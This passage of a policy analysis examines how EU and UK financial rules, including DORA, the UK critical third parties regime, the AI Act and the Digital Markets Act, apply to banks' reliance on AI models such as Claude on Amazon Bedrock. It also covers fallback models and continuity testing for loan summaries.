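| Model developer that is not designated | Its customers | The contract requires it |

No financial regulator seems to have published a decision on a failed AI model, so applying these rules to one is partly inference.

### The model stops and the cloud keeps running

Suppose Claude returns errors on Amazon Bedrock throughout Europe for five hours on a weekday, while AWS's logins, databases and networks work normally. One bank uses Claude to summarise loan files, and another uses it to decide which card payments to hold for fraud checks.

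In the EU, the lending bank probably reports nothing, because its loan officers read the files themselves and it may not class the summaries as part of a critical service. The payments bank has a stronger reason to report. It has lost a critical function for more than two hours, which meets one threshold for reporting, and it needs to meet only one more, such as costs above €100,000 or an effect on more than a tenth of the service's customers.

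The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS7/26* (2026) defines an operational incident as one that disrupts a service to an "end user external to the firm" or affects that user's data. This would include a model failure that stops a customer's card payment, but not one that only takes away a loan officer's summary tool. Even then, the bank has to report the incident to the PRA only if it threatens the bank's soundness or, if the bank is systemically important, financial stability. Some firms asked for numerical thresholds like DORA's, but the PRA refused because the same incident can affect a small bank and a large one very differently.

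If Bedrock counts as a systemic service, AWS must report too, and its report could give UK regulators far more information than any single bank's. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Incident Reporting* (2025), the initial report includes which services and countries the incident affects, when the provider expects to restore service, and the cause if known. The regulators also get the names of the affected firms, so they could see, for example, that 40 banks had lost Claude at the same time. EU authorities would have only the banks' reports, and some banks might blame AWS without mentioning the model.

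If the banks bought Claude directly from Anthropic, no supplier would have to report in either place.

Small losses could also go unreported because each bank checks only its own losses against the thresholds. If the outage costs ten banks €60,000 each, none crosses DORA's cost threshold, although together they lose €600,000.

### The answers get worse

As written, the UK rules for designated suppliers cover silent failures. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024), guidance issued jointly with the PRA and FCA, defines disruption to include degraded quality and "a service not performing as intended." A cloud provider could therefore have to report bad answers even if every request returned a success code.

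But the disruption must also be serious, and the provider must know about it. The routing bug of August 2025 affected so few requests on Bedrock that AWS could reasonably have considered it minor. The bug was much harder to dismiss on Anthropic's own interface, but Anthropic is not a designated supplier.

A bank that catches the error has even less reason to report it. If a summary gives the wrong number of missed payments and the loan officer corrects it before deciding on the loan, no customer suffers. The error is at most a near miss, and the PRA and FCA don't expect firms to report near misses. This saves a lot of paperwork, but it also deprives the regulators of the earliest evidence of a shared fault. Twenty banks could each correct a few bad summaries in the same week without the regulators hearing about it.

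DORA leaves more room for argument. It defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of the bank's network and information systems and harms data or services. A bank could argue that a bad summary leaves its systems secure and the loan file unchanged. A supervisor could reply that EU law treats the integrity of processed data as part of security, and that a summary is processed data. Even if the supervisor is right, the reporting deadlines start only after the bank discovers the problem, so a bank that takes five weeks to notice hasn't missed any deadline.

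Regulators are therefore unlikely to detect a silent failure from individual reports. Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium made a similar point in June 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). They said a provider's outage can spread trouble within minutes, while shared errors build up slowly and may show up only when firms compare results. They suggested more standardised reporting of AI incidents and voluntary reporting of outputs. The minutes record members' views and do not commit the Bank to either proposal.

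### The developer withdraws the model

When AWS withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it didn't have to send the UK regulators an incident report, because its designation took effect a month later. If the same thing happened today, the duty to report would depend partly on how the regulators define the service. AWS could argue that the disruption isn't serious if the service is Bedrock as a whole, since Bedrock would still be running with other models, but if the service is access to Fable 5, it would have stopped completely.

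A company's deliberate withdrawal of a model does not exempt anyone from reporting. For UK banks, the Prudential Regulation Authority declined to limit the definition of an incident to unplanned events, though it expects that well-managed planned interruptions will rarely meet the threshold. DORA requires the event to be unplanned by the bank, and no bank had planned to lose Fable 5.

Even so, probably few banks, if any, had to report the loss of a three-day-old model. The regulators could read about the withdrawal in the news, but incident reports would have shown which banks had been using the model, for what, and what they had switched to, which the news didn't cover.

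The ordinary retirement of a model would probably produce no reports. If AWS gives six months' notice that it will retire a version of Claude, and 30 banks move to the next one, nothing has failed, but all 30 may start judging borrowers slightly differently in the same month. From March 2027, UK banks will have to notify regulators of significant changes to material supplier arrangements, but a new version under the same AWS contract probably won't count as such a change.

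The banks may know little about such changes themselves. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February 2026 discussion of firms' limited view of models' design, performance changes and update schedules. Members added that suppliers often update models at short notice.

A developer can also refuse access from the start. According to Raconteur, British banks had only restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the government's AI adviser called a wake-up call. A bank that never had the model has no incident to report, even if it needed the model to find weaknesses in its own software.

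### Is the model part of the cloud service?

EU authorities designate a company rather than individual services, so AWS's lead overseer can examine Bedrock. It is less clear whether the overseer can treat Anthropic as an AWS subcontractor and ask AWS how it manages that relationship.

Banks' registers under DORA must include subcontractors that effectively underpin a service supporting a critical or important function, including those whose failure would impair the service's security or continuity. Anthropic is probably such a subcontractor, since Bedrock can't provide Claude without it, but the authorities do not seem to have said so publicly. AWS could object that Anthropic only supplies software, which AWS runs on its own machines. But the EU's register template lists software licensing as a type of technology service, and Anthropic also retires model versions and sets safeguards after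 delivery.

Where Anthropic runs the model itself, as in Microsoft Foundry, the bank accepts Anthropic's own terms, so Anthropic may be a direct supplier, with Microsoft merely selling access. The bank would then have to list Anthropic in its register, which would make the dependence easier for regulators to see. But Microsoft's designation might cover little more than login and billing, and no designated company would be running the model.

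The UK definitions make it easier to count a developer as part of the supply chain. According to the Bank of England, a designated company's supply chain includes anyone who directly or indirectly provides "infrastructure, goods, services or other inputs". A model's weights are clearly an input. A supplier becomes a "key nth party provider" if it is essential to delivering a systemic service to one or more firms. If Bedrock were a systemic service and one bank's use of it depended on Claude, Anthropic would probably qualify, even if other banks used other models.

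All of this depends on whether Bedrock is systemic, which the public doesn't know, though AWS may. According to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*, the Treasury described a process in 2024, before the regulators had finished their rules, in which it would tell each company at designation which of its services were material.

Even if Anthropic were a key supplier, AWS would have to manage the risk, and Anthropic would have no direct obligations to the regulators. The regulators can demand information from other companies in a designated supplier's group, but Amazon's minority stake probably isn't enough to make Anthropic part of that group.

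### What the EU's AI Act requires of developers

The EU regulates model developers directly through its AI Act. Since 2 August 2025, companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law.

Developers of the most capable models have additional duties. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks it could pose to the public, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and protect the model from attack and theft.

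A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral are among the signatories. The code requires them to always examine four risks: loss of human control over the model, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks. A developer could study what would happen if thousands of firms lost access to its model on the same day, but the code doesn't specifically require that.

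The definition of a serious incident also leaves out most outages. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A bank's payment system might be critical infrastructure, but if Claude fails for five hours and payments then resume, the disruption isn't irreversible. When a disruption does meet the definition, the code gives developers two days to make their first report.

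A silent failure is slightly more likely to be reportable. If a faulty model caused banks to refuse loans to people of one ethnic origin, that could breach fundamental rights law, but the developer might not have to report a model that miscounted random borrowers' missed payments.

The security duty doesn't guarantee a working service either. It is mainly meant to stop criminals or foreign governments from stealing the weights and using them without safeguards, so a developer could protect its weights and still switch off the model.

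The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025. It can demand information, test models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the EU could have a model removed from every cloud in Europe. The AI Act doesn't oblige developers to keep a model available.

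Cecchetti and colleagues see the same gap. In their December 2025 report for the ESRB's scientific committee, they wrote that AI rules, including the AI Act, understandably focus on protecting individuals and limiting firms' legal liability, but may not go far enough against risks to the whole financial system.

### Should regulators designate model developers?

British MPs have pressed hardest for designation. In January 2026, the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year. The committee didn't understand why the Treasury had left its new powers unused for more than a year. The committee wanted the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, to issue a formal recommendation if progress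 remained slow.

The government's reply, published in April, did not commit to designating any AI company. The Treasury was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions that year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury", according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*.

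The Treasury's four designations in July met the cloud part of the recommendation but left out Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026), Rachel Blake, the minister responsible, told the committee that she expected further designations but only of "a small number" of suppliers, and she did not rule out AI developers.

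UK law wouldn't prevent the Treasury from designating an AI model provider as a critical third party. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* notes that there is no limit on the number of designations. The Treasury can also designate a company without a recommendation from the regulators, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*.

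The AI Consortium's discussions support the committee's concern but not necessarily its remedy. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) record that members listed five risks in October 2025: supplier concentration, capacity shortages, weak assurance, scarce talent, and "contagion and disruption from model updates". Members also warned that firms using similar models could make the same errors even if the models came from different vendors.

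By June 2026, a survey within the members' professional network had found that firms relied more on finished software products than on models they host themselves. The sample was limited, but the result suggests that many banks use models through vendors they can't easily replace. The Bank of England's attendance list for that meeting includes people from banks, AWS and Bloomberg, but nobody from Anthropic or OpenAI.

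Cecchetti and colleagues write, in general terms, that the main companies developing AI are outside financial supervisors' purview and that a small number of providers can create single points of failure. Their summary calls for changes to capital and liquidity rules, labels showing where financial products use AI, and better-equipped supervisors, but designating developers is not among its main proposals. They also want AI providers to bear some of the risk they create, which might give a developer more reason to prevent a failure than a reporting duty would.

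### The case for waiting

Banks can usually replace a model faster than a cloud, and most customers who lost Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8. According to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026), the availability of substitutes will probably influence future UK designations. DORA also makes it a criterion. By this measure, a model developer looks less critical than a cloud provider.

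The argument is strongest while banks use models for simple tasks and keep a tested alternative. It is weaker if a bank's fraud system depends on one model's behaviour, or if 50 banks try to switch to the same second model at once.

Few important functions seem to depend on frontier models so far. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that presented systemic risk. She also rejected the Treasury Select Committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. She wrote that an AI provider could become a critical third party if regulators judged that its failure would threaten financial stability.

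This is the best reason not to have designated Anthropic or OpenAI in July 2026, but it may not hold for long. Breeden herself expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms used more advanced AI. Designation is also slow. The Treasury's 2024 process allowed about six months from its first letter to a decision, and a designated company then has a year to map its systemic services. If the Treasury wrote to a developer in January 2027, the map might not be due until July 2028.

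Oversight would also cost money, though there seems to be no public estimate for model developers. When the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) consulted on its new reporting rules, some firms complained that complying with DORA had cost much more than the PRA estimated its own rules would. The PRA kept its estimate because the firms supplied no new figures. These were banks' costs, and a developer would have others, including tests, annual self-assessments and staff who understand financial regulation. Such staff may be scarce. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants at the Bank's meetings with financial firms said that uneven familiarity with regulation slowed contract talks with AI suppliers.

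Designation as a critical third party wouldn't prevent every failure either. If Anthropic had been designated by June 2026, American law would still have required it to obey the US government, and UK regulators could not have overridden that. But they could have required it to plan for a sudden withdrawal and to tell them which British banks had lost the model.

Knowing which banks depend on a model might justify some cost, but regulators could get much of that information more cheaply. From March 2027, UK firms must keep registers of their material suppliers and submit them every year, and the FCA expects to use them to identify future critical third parties, according to Morrison Foerster. Regulators could use the registers to count the banks that depend on Anthropic before deciding whether to designate it, if the registers list models and their developers as well as direct suppliers. Otherwise,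 a bank that uses Claude on Bedrock will appear as a customer of AWS.

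## What can a firm do to keep working when its model fails?

Under DORA, a bank that rents a model stays fully responsible for the work it uses the model to do, so it needs a plan in case the model stops working or its answers get worse. The law already requires most of the paperwork: a register of technology contracts, an assessment of concentration, certain contract terms and, for services that support critical or important functions, a tested exit plan. But a bank could probably complete all of this for AWS without planning what to do if it lost access to Claude.

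### DORA's duties, applied to a model

The table shows what a bank would have to add. The entries in the last column are suggestions, since DORA doesn't mention model versions or safety filters.

| Duty | An entry that covers only the cloud | What would cover the model too |
|---|---|---|
| Contract register (Article 28) | AWS supplies Bedrock to the lending desk | The developer, the exact version, the fallback, and vendors' products that use the same model |
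| Concentration assessment (Article 29) | How many important functions depend on AWS | How many depend on each developer and version, through any cloud or vendor |
| Contract terms (Article 30) | Uptime, data locations, audits, help with leaving | Notice of changes to versions and filters, and targets for slow, refused and wrong answers |
| Exit plan (Article 28) | Moving data and software to another cloud | A tested replacement model and a manual procedure |

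The European Commission set standard templates for the register in an implementing rule in November 2024 (Elvinger Hoss, 2025), but a bank can add columns to its own copy. If it recorded model versions there, it could find every affected system within minutes of a notice that a model is being withdrawn.

Article 29 of the European Union's regulation requires a bank to consider whether a supplier would be hard to replace and whether several important functions would depend on the same supplier or on closely connected ones. A bank that checks only which cloud each system uses would miss that two systems using Claude through different clouds would both stop if Claude were withdrawn. It would find this by checking which model each system uses.

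Article 30 requires contracts for critical or important functions to set precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets. Standard access to Anthropic's own interface has no availability target, so a bank would probably need to negotiate a contract before relying on it for such a function. The supplier must also warn the bank of developments that could materially affect the service. The bank would do well to specify in the contract that these include a stricter filter or a new default version.

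A bank's exit plan has to allow for a decline in service quality as well as the supplier's failure. The EU's technical standard on managing technology risk adds political instability in the supplier's country to the scenarios. Silent failures and government orders like the one of June 2026 therefore fit within the existing rules, but each bank has to write them into its own plan.

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, published non-binding guidance on applying DORA to AI, the *Orientierungshilfe KI*, in December 2025. It warns that unannounced changes to a rented model make testing harder. It lists a cloud outage, corrupted data and trouble with a subcontractor as examples of emergencies to rehearse, but not the loss of a model.

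According to Jones Day's summary, *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), the guidance also covers the "portability of models and data". A bank leaving a cloud can take a model it owns, but not a copy of Claude. It can also take its instructions, test files, logs and any examples it used for training, and BaFin advises regularly storing such material outside that cloud.

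### Five fallbacks

The table assumes that the bank's main model is Claude on Amazon Bedrock.

| Fallback | Failures it covers | Failures it doesn't cover | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Claude version | A flaw in the new version, or its withdrawal | Faults or orders that affect all of Anthropic's models | Keeping the old version tested until it retires |
| Second developer's model | Errors, refusals, retirement or withdrawal at Anthropic | A fault in a shared cloud or gateway, or an order covering both developers | A second set of instructions, tests and approvals |
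| Self-hosted open-weight model | The developer's outages, retirements, withdrawals and filter changes | The bank's own setup faults, and work too hard for the model | Chips and specialist staff, even when idle |
| Queue | Short outages and rate limits | Long withdrawals and urgent work | Delay and a backlog |
| Manual procedure | All of them, for a limited amount of work | High volumes over a long period | Staff time and regular practice |

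None of these helps with a silent failure until someone notices it.

Going back to an older version of the same model is usually the easiest fallback, and it worked for customers who returned to Opus 4.8 in June 2026. It would have done little for Anthropic's direct customers on 23 November, when several Claude models failed together. BaFin suggests using models from several developers to reduce dependence on one, but acknowledges that this takes more work to operate and maintain.

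A bank can combine the options by holding loan files in a queue for the first half hour, switching to a second model for days or weeks, and having loan officers read the most urgent files themselves. DORA lets firms match their effort to the importance of the service, so a bank that uses a model only to draft marketing emails can wait for it to come back.

It also makes sense to send the second model a small share of the normal work, perhaps 5%. Otherwise the bank may discover during an outage that a permission has expired or that the second model's rate limit is too low.

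### Running the spare model in-house

A bank that runs an open-weight model itself avoids faults in the developer's service but has to deal with the faults that come with operating a model. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 705 failures that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen had reported on the models' GitHub pages by April 2025. About 61% were crashes and 34% were wrong output, such as meaningless or repetitive text. The rest were hangs and slow performance.

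Most of the failures arose outside the model. Environment problems, such as incompatible software libraries or too little memory, caused about 45% of them, and users' settings and coding mistakes caused another quarter. One user's model ran six to seven times slower inside a software container than directly on the same machine. Another 9% involved numerical precision, including problems with quantisation, which stores a model's weights in less precise numbers to save memory.

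The study can't show how often self-hosted models fail, because nobody knows how many people ran them without trouble. Many people who post on GitHub are probably also less experienced than a bank's engineers. But an idle spare is especially exposed to this kind of fault. If the bank updates a library in March and first starts the model during an outage in September, it may only then discover that the two don't work together.

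Self-hosting also limits capacity. BaFin points out that a firm must buy more hardware to expand a system on its own premises, whereas a cloud customer can often request more capacity. A bank could buy only enough hardware for its urgent files and queue the others.

### What else changes with the model

Changing the address where the bank's software sends requests takes minutes, but the new model may not do the same job. The most useful measurements come from Verint, a software company whose question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month, mainly for contact-centre staff. Its products need a new model roughly every 12 months because the old one is retired.

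*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of 11 possible replacements for Claude 3 Haiku as it approached retirement. All 11 had passed Verint's internal checks. The tests began with the prompt, or written instructions, that Verint had used for Haiku.

Two of OpenAI's open-weight models couldn't reliably produce XML, the structured text that Verint's software reads. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had the same problem until the researchers added examples to the prompt. On Verint's own questions, Amazon's Nova Micro had a share of correct answers 9.3 percentage points lower than Haiku's (90% interval 3.6 to 15.9). The researchers couldn't rule out a decline with two other models, so they rejected those too. They also rejected Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was too slow.

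The remaining five answered more accurately than Haiku. So the planned switch improved the service, but a firm picking one of the 11 at random would have had a 55% chance of getting a model that Verint rejected. An emergency switch may also turn out worse than Verint's, because Verint was replacing an old, small model, while a bank that suddenly loses the best model available will probably have to accept a weaker one.

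The old prompt worked surprisingly well with the new models. Casey and colleagues adapted it to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite by hand and with two automatic tools, but no version was clearly better overall. The version from Amazon's tool scored 3.3 points lower on a public set of questions.

The makers of Tursio, a commercial application, had more trouble when they moved it to GPT-4.1. Their prompts grew from a few lines to a page, and *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes the effort as significant even with a set of tests prepared for the move.

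Tuning a prompt for one model can make it work worse on others. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts, each tuned for one model, on seven others. One prompt helped all seven, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite, which had improved its own model's performance the most, made five of the seven perform worse.

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) also found large differences in how well shortened prompts worked on other models, though it tested them on chess puzzles, which are very different from loan files. Most still worked, but the results depended on which model the prompt had been shortened for, and using a larger model to shorten it didn't necessarily make it more portable. A bank therefore has to test its own prompt on its fallback model.

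Those tests are also hard to grade. Verint used another model to grade the answers because people could grade only a few. On Verint's questions, the best automatic grader accepted about 38% of the answers that people had marked as wrong. Casey and colleagues measured that error and corrected for it in their comparison. A bank that trusted such a grader without checking it might approve a bad fallback.

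Prompts are only part of the work:

- **Tool formats.** A model may call tools, such as a search of the bank's records. Developers expect different formats for such calls and for standing instructions, so the bank's software has to translate between them.
- **Fine-tuning.** If the bank has trained a model further on its own examples, it can't transfer the result to another developer's model. It has to train again.
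- **Staff habits.** Loan officers learn where one model tends to go wrong, and after a switch they may look in the wrong places. None of these studies measures that effect.

### When the switch causes the failure

A gateway can switch between models automatically, but it can also fail. Pandey and Singh's *Failure Atlas* (July 2026) classifies gateway failures by which of five layers they begin in and by whether they are loud or silent.

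| Layer | Failures in the catalogue | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Network and transport | One slow call blocks every other request | Loud |
| Streaming and protocol | Separate tool calls merge into one | Silent |
| State and session | Simultaneous requests overwrite or mix conversations | Silent |
| Model behaviour | None with good enough evidence | |
| Governance and cost | A stuck usage counter blocks all new requests; retry storms | Loud |

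In the streaming failure, the gateway gave every tool call in an answer the number 0, so the customer's software joined the calls' contents. The response counted as a success, and an error appeared only at the next step of the conversation, where it looked like a network problem.

The test system nearly always passed the right history to the fallback model when it handled five conversations at once, but did so only about 28% of the time with 100, because some requests contained fragments of other people's conversations. Such mixing could do more harm in a bank, where one borrower's debts might appear in another's loan summary, which would be a breach of confidentiality as well as a mistake.

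Retry storms are easier to notice and prevent. The bank's software should wait longer after each failed attempt, for example one second, then two, then four, and add a random delay so that its programs don't all retry at once. A circuit breaker, which stops requests to a failing service for a while, also helps. But these measures don't increase the fallback's capacity. In the simulation, 100 programs turned to a fallback that accepted 15 requests a minute, so even perfectly spaced requests would have taken more than six minutes to get through.

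Switching models in the middle of a conversation can also lose information from earlier messages. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) simulated 750 such switches. The second model's answer used the earlier information 99.2% of the time when the gateway forwarded the whole conversation, but almost never when it forwarded only the latest message.

That contrast was nearly guaranteed, because the second design discarded the information. The authors work for Metriqual, which makes a gateway that keeps it. This fault poses little risk to a bank that puts the whole loan file in each request, but an AI agent halfway through a ten-step credit check could lose the first five steps and continue without them.

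### A continuity test for loan summaries

Suppose a bank classes lending as a critical or important function and handles 240 loan files in an eight-hour day. A loan officer needs 20 minutes per file with the model's summary and 50 minutes without it. Ten officers can therefore finish all 240 files when the model works, but only 96 when it doesn't.

The bank uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock and keeps GPT on Azure as its fallback. It tested GPT on 300 old files and found no serious errors, which suggests with 95% confidence that the serious error rate is below about 1%. It could not run this test during an outage. If officers checked only 30 summaries and found no serious errors, the rate could still be almost 10%.

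The technical standard requires the bank's plan to state what triggers it, what ends it and how quickly work must resume. Central counterparties and securities depositories must resume their critical functions within two hours, but a bank sets its own limit. The numbers below are examples.

| Part of the test | Rule | What the bank measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Five test requests fail in a row, one a minute; or at least two of 20 daily reference summaries contain a wrong key fact; or a supplier announces a withdrawal | Time from the fault to the alarm |
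| Time limit | GPT takes over within two hours, or officers start reading files without summaries | Time to the first usable summary, and the number of files waiting |
| Quality check | GPT gets at least 19 of the 20 reference files right, and officers compare its first 30 summaries with the full files | Errors and extra staff time |
| Return to normal | Claude works for an hour, passes the reference files, then takes 10%, 50% and finally all of the work | New errors, and files that nobody processed |

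At 10:00 on the day of the test, administrators remove the lending system's permission to call Claude. The alarm should sound at about 10:05, and the system should queue new files instead of retrying them endlessly. By 10:20 the manager on duty has confirmed the fault and ordered the switch to GPT. GPT passes the reference check at 10:30, when 15 files are waiting, and starts on the queue. The officers check its first 30 summaries in full, which takes them an extra 15 hours in total.

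If GPT fails the check or doesn't respond by noon, 60 files will be waiting, and the officers will start on the most urgent. This works for a day or two. If the disruption lasted 12 working days, as the loss of Fable 5 did, the backlog would reach 1,728 files. The technical standard requires firms to test whether a critical function can run on its backup for long enough, so the bank should calculate how long it can work this way, even if it rehearses for only one day.

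A silent failure needs a separate exercise, in which the test team changes the number of missed payments in several reference summaries in a copy of the system and sees whether anyone reacts. The bank can also calculate how sensitive its daily check is. If Claude normally gets 1% of reference files wrong, the check will raise a false alarm about four times a year. If a fault raises the error rate to 20%, the check has a 93% chance of catching it on any given day, but if the rate rises only to 2%, the chance is 6%.

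When the check fails, the bank can't trust the summaries written since it last passed, which could be 240 files or more. Officers have to reread them, starting with loans the bank has approved but not yet paid out. They can do this only if the system recorded which model and version wrote each summary, and when.

The bank should take as much care switching back to Claude as switching away from it. When Fable 5 came back, its filter and Bedrock regions had changed, so the bank should check the region, the refusals and the reference files before it sends real work back. It should also keep GPT available until Claude has handled a full day's files.

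BaFin says firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year, but that may not be often enough for a model. If the bank replaces Claude or GPT about as often as Verint changes its models, last year's test may be a poor guide to the pair it uses now. The bank should therefore repeat at least the quality check whenever either model, its filter or the prompt changes.

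## Will the EU's cloud laws loosen the dependence?

A bank that keeps GPT on Azure as a spare for Claude on AWS has to pay two suppliers, copy data between them and connect both to its own systems. Two EU laws and a proposed third could make some of this cheaper or easier. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest digital platforms may treat their customers and rivals, and it has covered AWS and Azure since 8 December 2026. The Data Act gives cloud customers a right to switch providers. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set rules for public bodies that buy cloud and AI services. All three deal mainly with the infrastructure layer.

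| Law | Whom it binds | Infrastructure layer | Model layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | Amazon for AWS, Microsoft for Azure | Yes: leaving, moving data, choosing other software | Partly: how the two clouds sell models, but not what developers do to them |
| Data Act | Cloud providers of every size | Yes: leaving and moving data | Partly: the customer's prompts, answers and most logs, but usually not the model |
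| Cloud and AI Development Act (proposed) | Public bodies, and indirectly their suppliers | Yes: location, ownership and control | Possibly, at the strictest levels |

### How AWS and Azure became gatekeepers

The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms many businesses need to reach their customers. The European Commission normally identifies them by size. A company must have annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years or a market value of at least €75 billion, and its service must have at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 business users in the EU (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*).

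Cloud providers had escaped because they sell mainly through corporate contracts, which makes individual users hard to count. A bank with 30,000 employees and five million customers could count as one user of AWS, or 30,000, or five million.

The Commission can also designate a company below the thresholds after an investigation. In November 2025 it opened separate investigations into AWS and Azure, and a third into whether the DMA can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). By June 2026 it had reached the preliminary view that AWS and Azure were both important gateways between businesses and their customers (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026).

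The final decision confirmed this. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* explains that the two companies are the EU's largest cloud providers, have led the market for nearly two decades, and have proprietary technical features that make it hard for businesses to leave. A bank that has built its lending system around AWS's own database and login service would have to rewrite part of the system to run it elsewhere.

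The Commission added that large investments in AI services reinforce this dependence. It is concerned that AI ties customers more tightly to their cloud. The announcement doesn't mention that a model might fail or disappear while the cloud keeps working.

The Commission investigated only Amazon and Microsoft, and doesn't seem to have explained why it left out Google Cloud. Google Cloud is smaller than either, which may be the whole reason. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports Microsoft's objection that ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini could distort competition.

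Microsoft has an obvious interest in raising this objection, but the objection has some merit for frontier models. A bank that uses Gemini on Google Cloud depends on one company for both the model and the cloud, and the designations give the bank no new rights there.

Amazon called the decision wrong on the facts and the law, and plans to appeal to the EU courts. An appeal doesn't normally suspend such a decision, so Amazon, like Microsoft, will probably have to comply by June 2027.

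### What the two clouds will have to change

By the same deadline, both companies must send the Commission a report on how they comply and publish a summary of it, according to GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026). A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches, according to Zhang and Zhang's *欧盟将两美企列为首批云计算服务“守门人”企业* (2026).

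Some of the obligations could help a bank prepare a fallback:

- **Moving data.** Kirkwood expects Article 6(9), which requires continuous, real-time data portability, to help customers change clouds. A bank could also use it to keep an up-to-date copy of its loan files on Azure, ready for GPT if Claude failed.
- **Choosing other software.** Article 6(6) forbids a gatekeeper to restrict switching between software and services that users reach through its platform. It might, for instance, stop AWS from making a Mistral model harder to use on Bedrock than Amazon's own Nova.
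- **Leaving.** A Commission official said the clouds may not impose disproportionate conditions, such as financial penalties, on customers who end their contracts, Faisal reports.

It is unclear how the rule on leaving would apply to spending commitments. Suppose a bank has promised to spend €10 million with AWS in return for a discount, and wants to leave after spending €6 million. The bank could call the remaining €4 million a penalty for leaving. AWS could reply that the bank has already received the discount. The Commission doesn't appear to have said publicly which view it would take.

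The official also said that the clouds may not use information from services they host to compete with those services. This could protect developers such as Anthropic, whose prices and commercial terms the clouds can see. If the rule stopped Amazon from promoting its own Nova models with what it learns from selling Claude, it would help competition between models, and the bank might eventually have more models to choose from.

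None of this puts a duty on Anthropic or OpenAI, which the Commission has not designated. Either company can still retire a model version, tighten a filter, or withdraw a model from both AWS and Azure on the same day.

The DMA also lacks a working rule on using several clouds together. Zhang and Zhang list interoperability, which lets different companies' services work together, among gatekeepers' duties. But Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the existing interoperability rules don't yet apply to cloud computing, according to The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026). The Commission is considering extending them so that customers can more easily use several providers at once. The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) reports that the Commission's third investigation was still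 open when it designated the two clouds.

An extension might let the bank use one set of permissions and one activity log for Claude on AWS and GPT on Azure. That would save its administrators work, but the bank would still have to test GPT on its loan files.

### What a customer may take away under the Data Act

From 12 January 2027, cloud providers may no longer charge customers for switching to another provider, including for transferring their data out. According to GeekRadar, the ban doesn't cover ordinary service fees, early-termination terms or the customer's own engineering work.

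Free transfers matter much more for databases than for AI. If a bank sends a model 60,000 loan files a year, each containing about 100 kilobytes of text, it sends six gigabytes. At an assumed price of €0.10 a gigabyte, moving that text would cost €0.60, while moving a 500-terabyte archive would cost €50,000.

The law also treats customers who leave a cloud differently from those who use two side by side. A provider may still charge customers who use two clouds what their data transfers cost it. A bank that copies its files to Azure every night as a fallback may therefore keep paying for those transfers after January.

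How much the old provider must help a departing customer depends on the type of service. For basic infrastructure, such as rented machines and storage, it must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the features both services share. For other services, the rules cover open interfaces and data export. A model on Bedrock almost certainly falls into the second group, so AWS has to let the bank export its data but doesn't have to make another model behave like Claude.

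GeekRadar illustrates the remaining work with an online shop that copies all its product photographs to a second cloud. The shop stays broken until the new storage triggers the program that makes thumbnails and that program has the right permissions. A bank would have similar trouble with the software that passes loan files to a model.

The Data Act covers a customer's input and output data, including metadata generated by the customer's use of the service. It excludes material protected as the intellectual property or trade secrets of the provider or a third party. It doesn't mention prompts or fine-tuned models by name. The table applies the Act's definition to a bank, but no court or regulator seems to have tested these readings yet.

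| What the bank wants to take | Does the right cover it? | Use with another developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and past answers | Yes | Yes, after testing |
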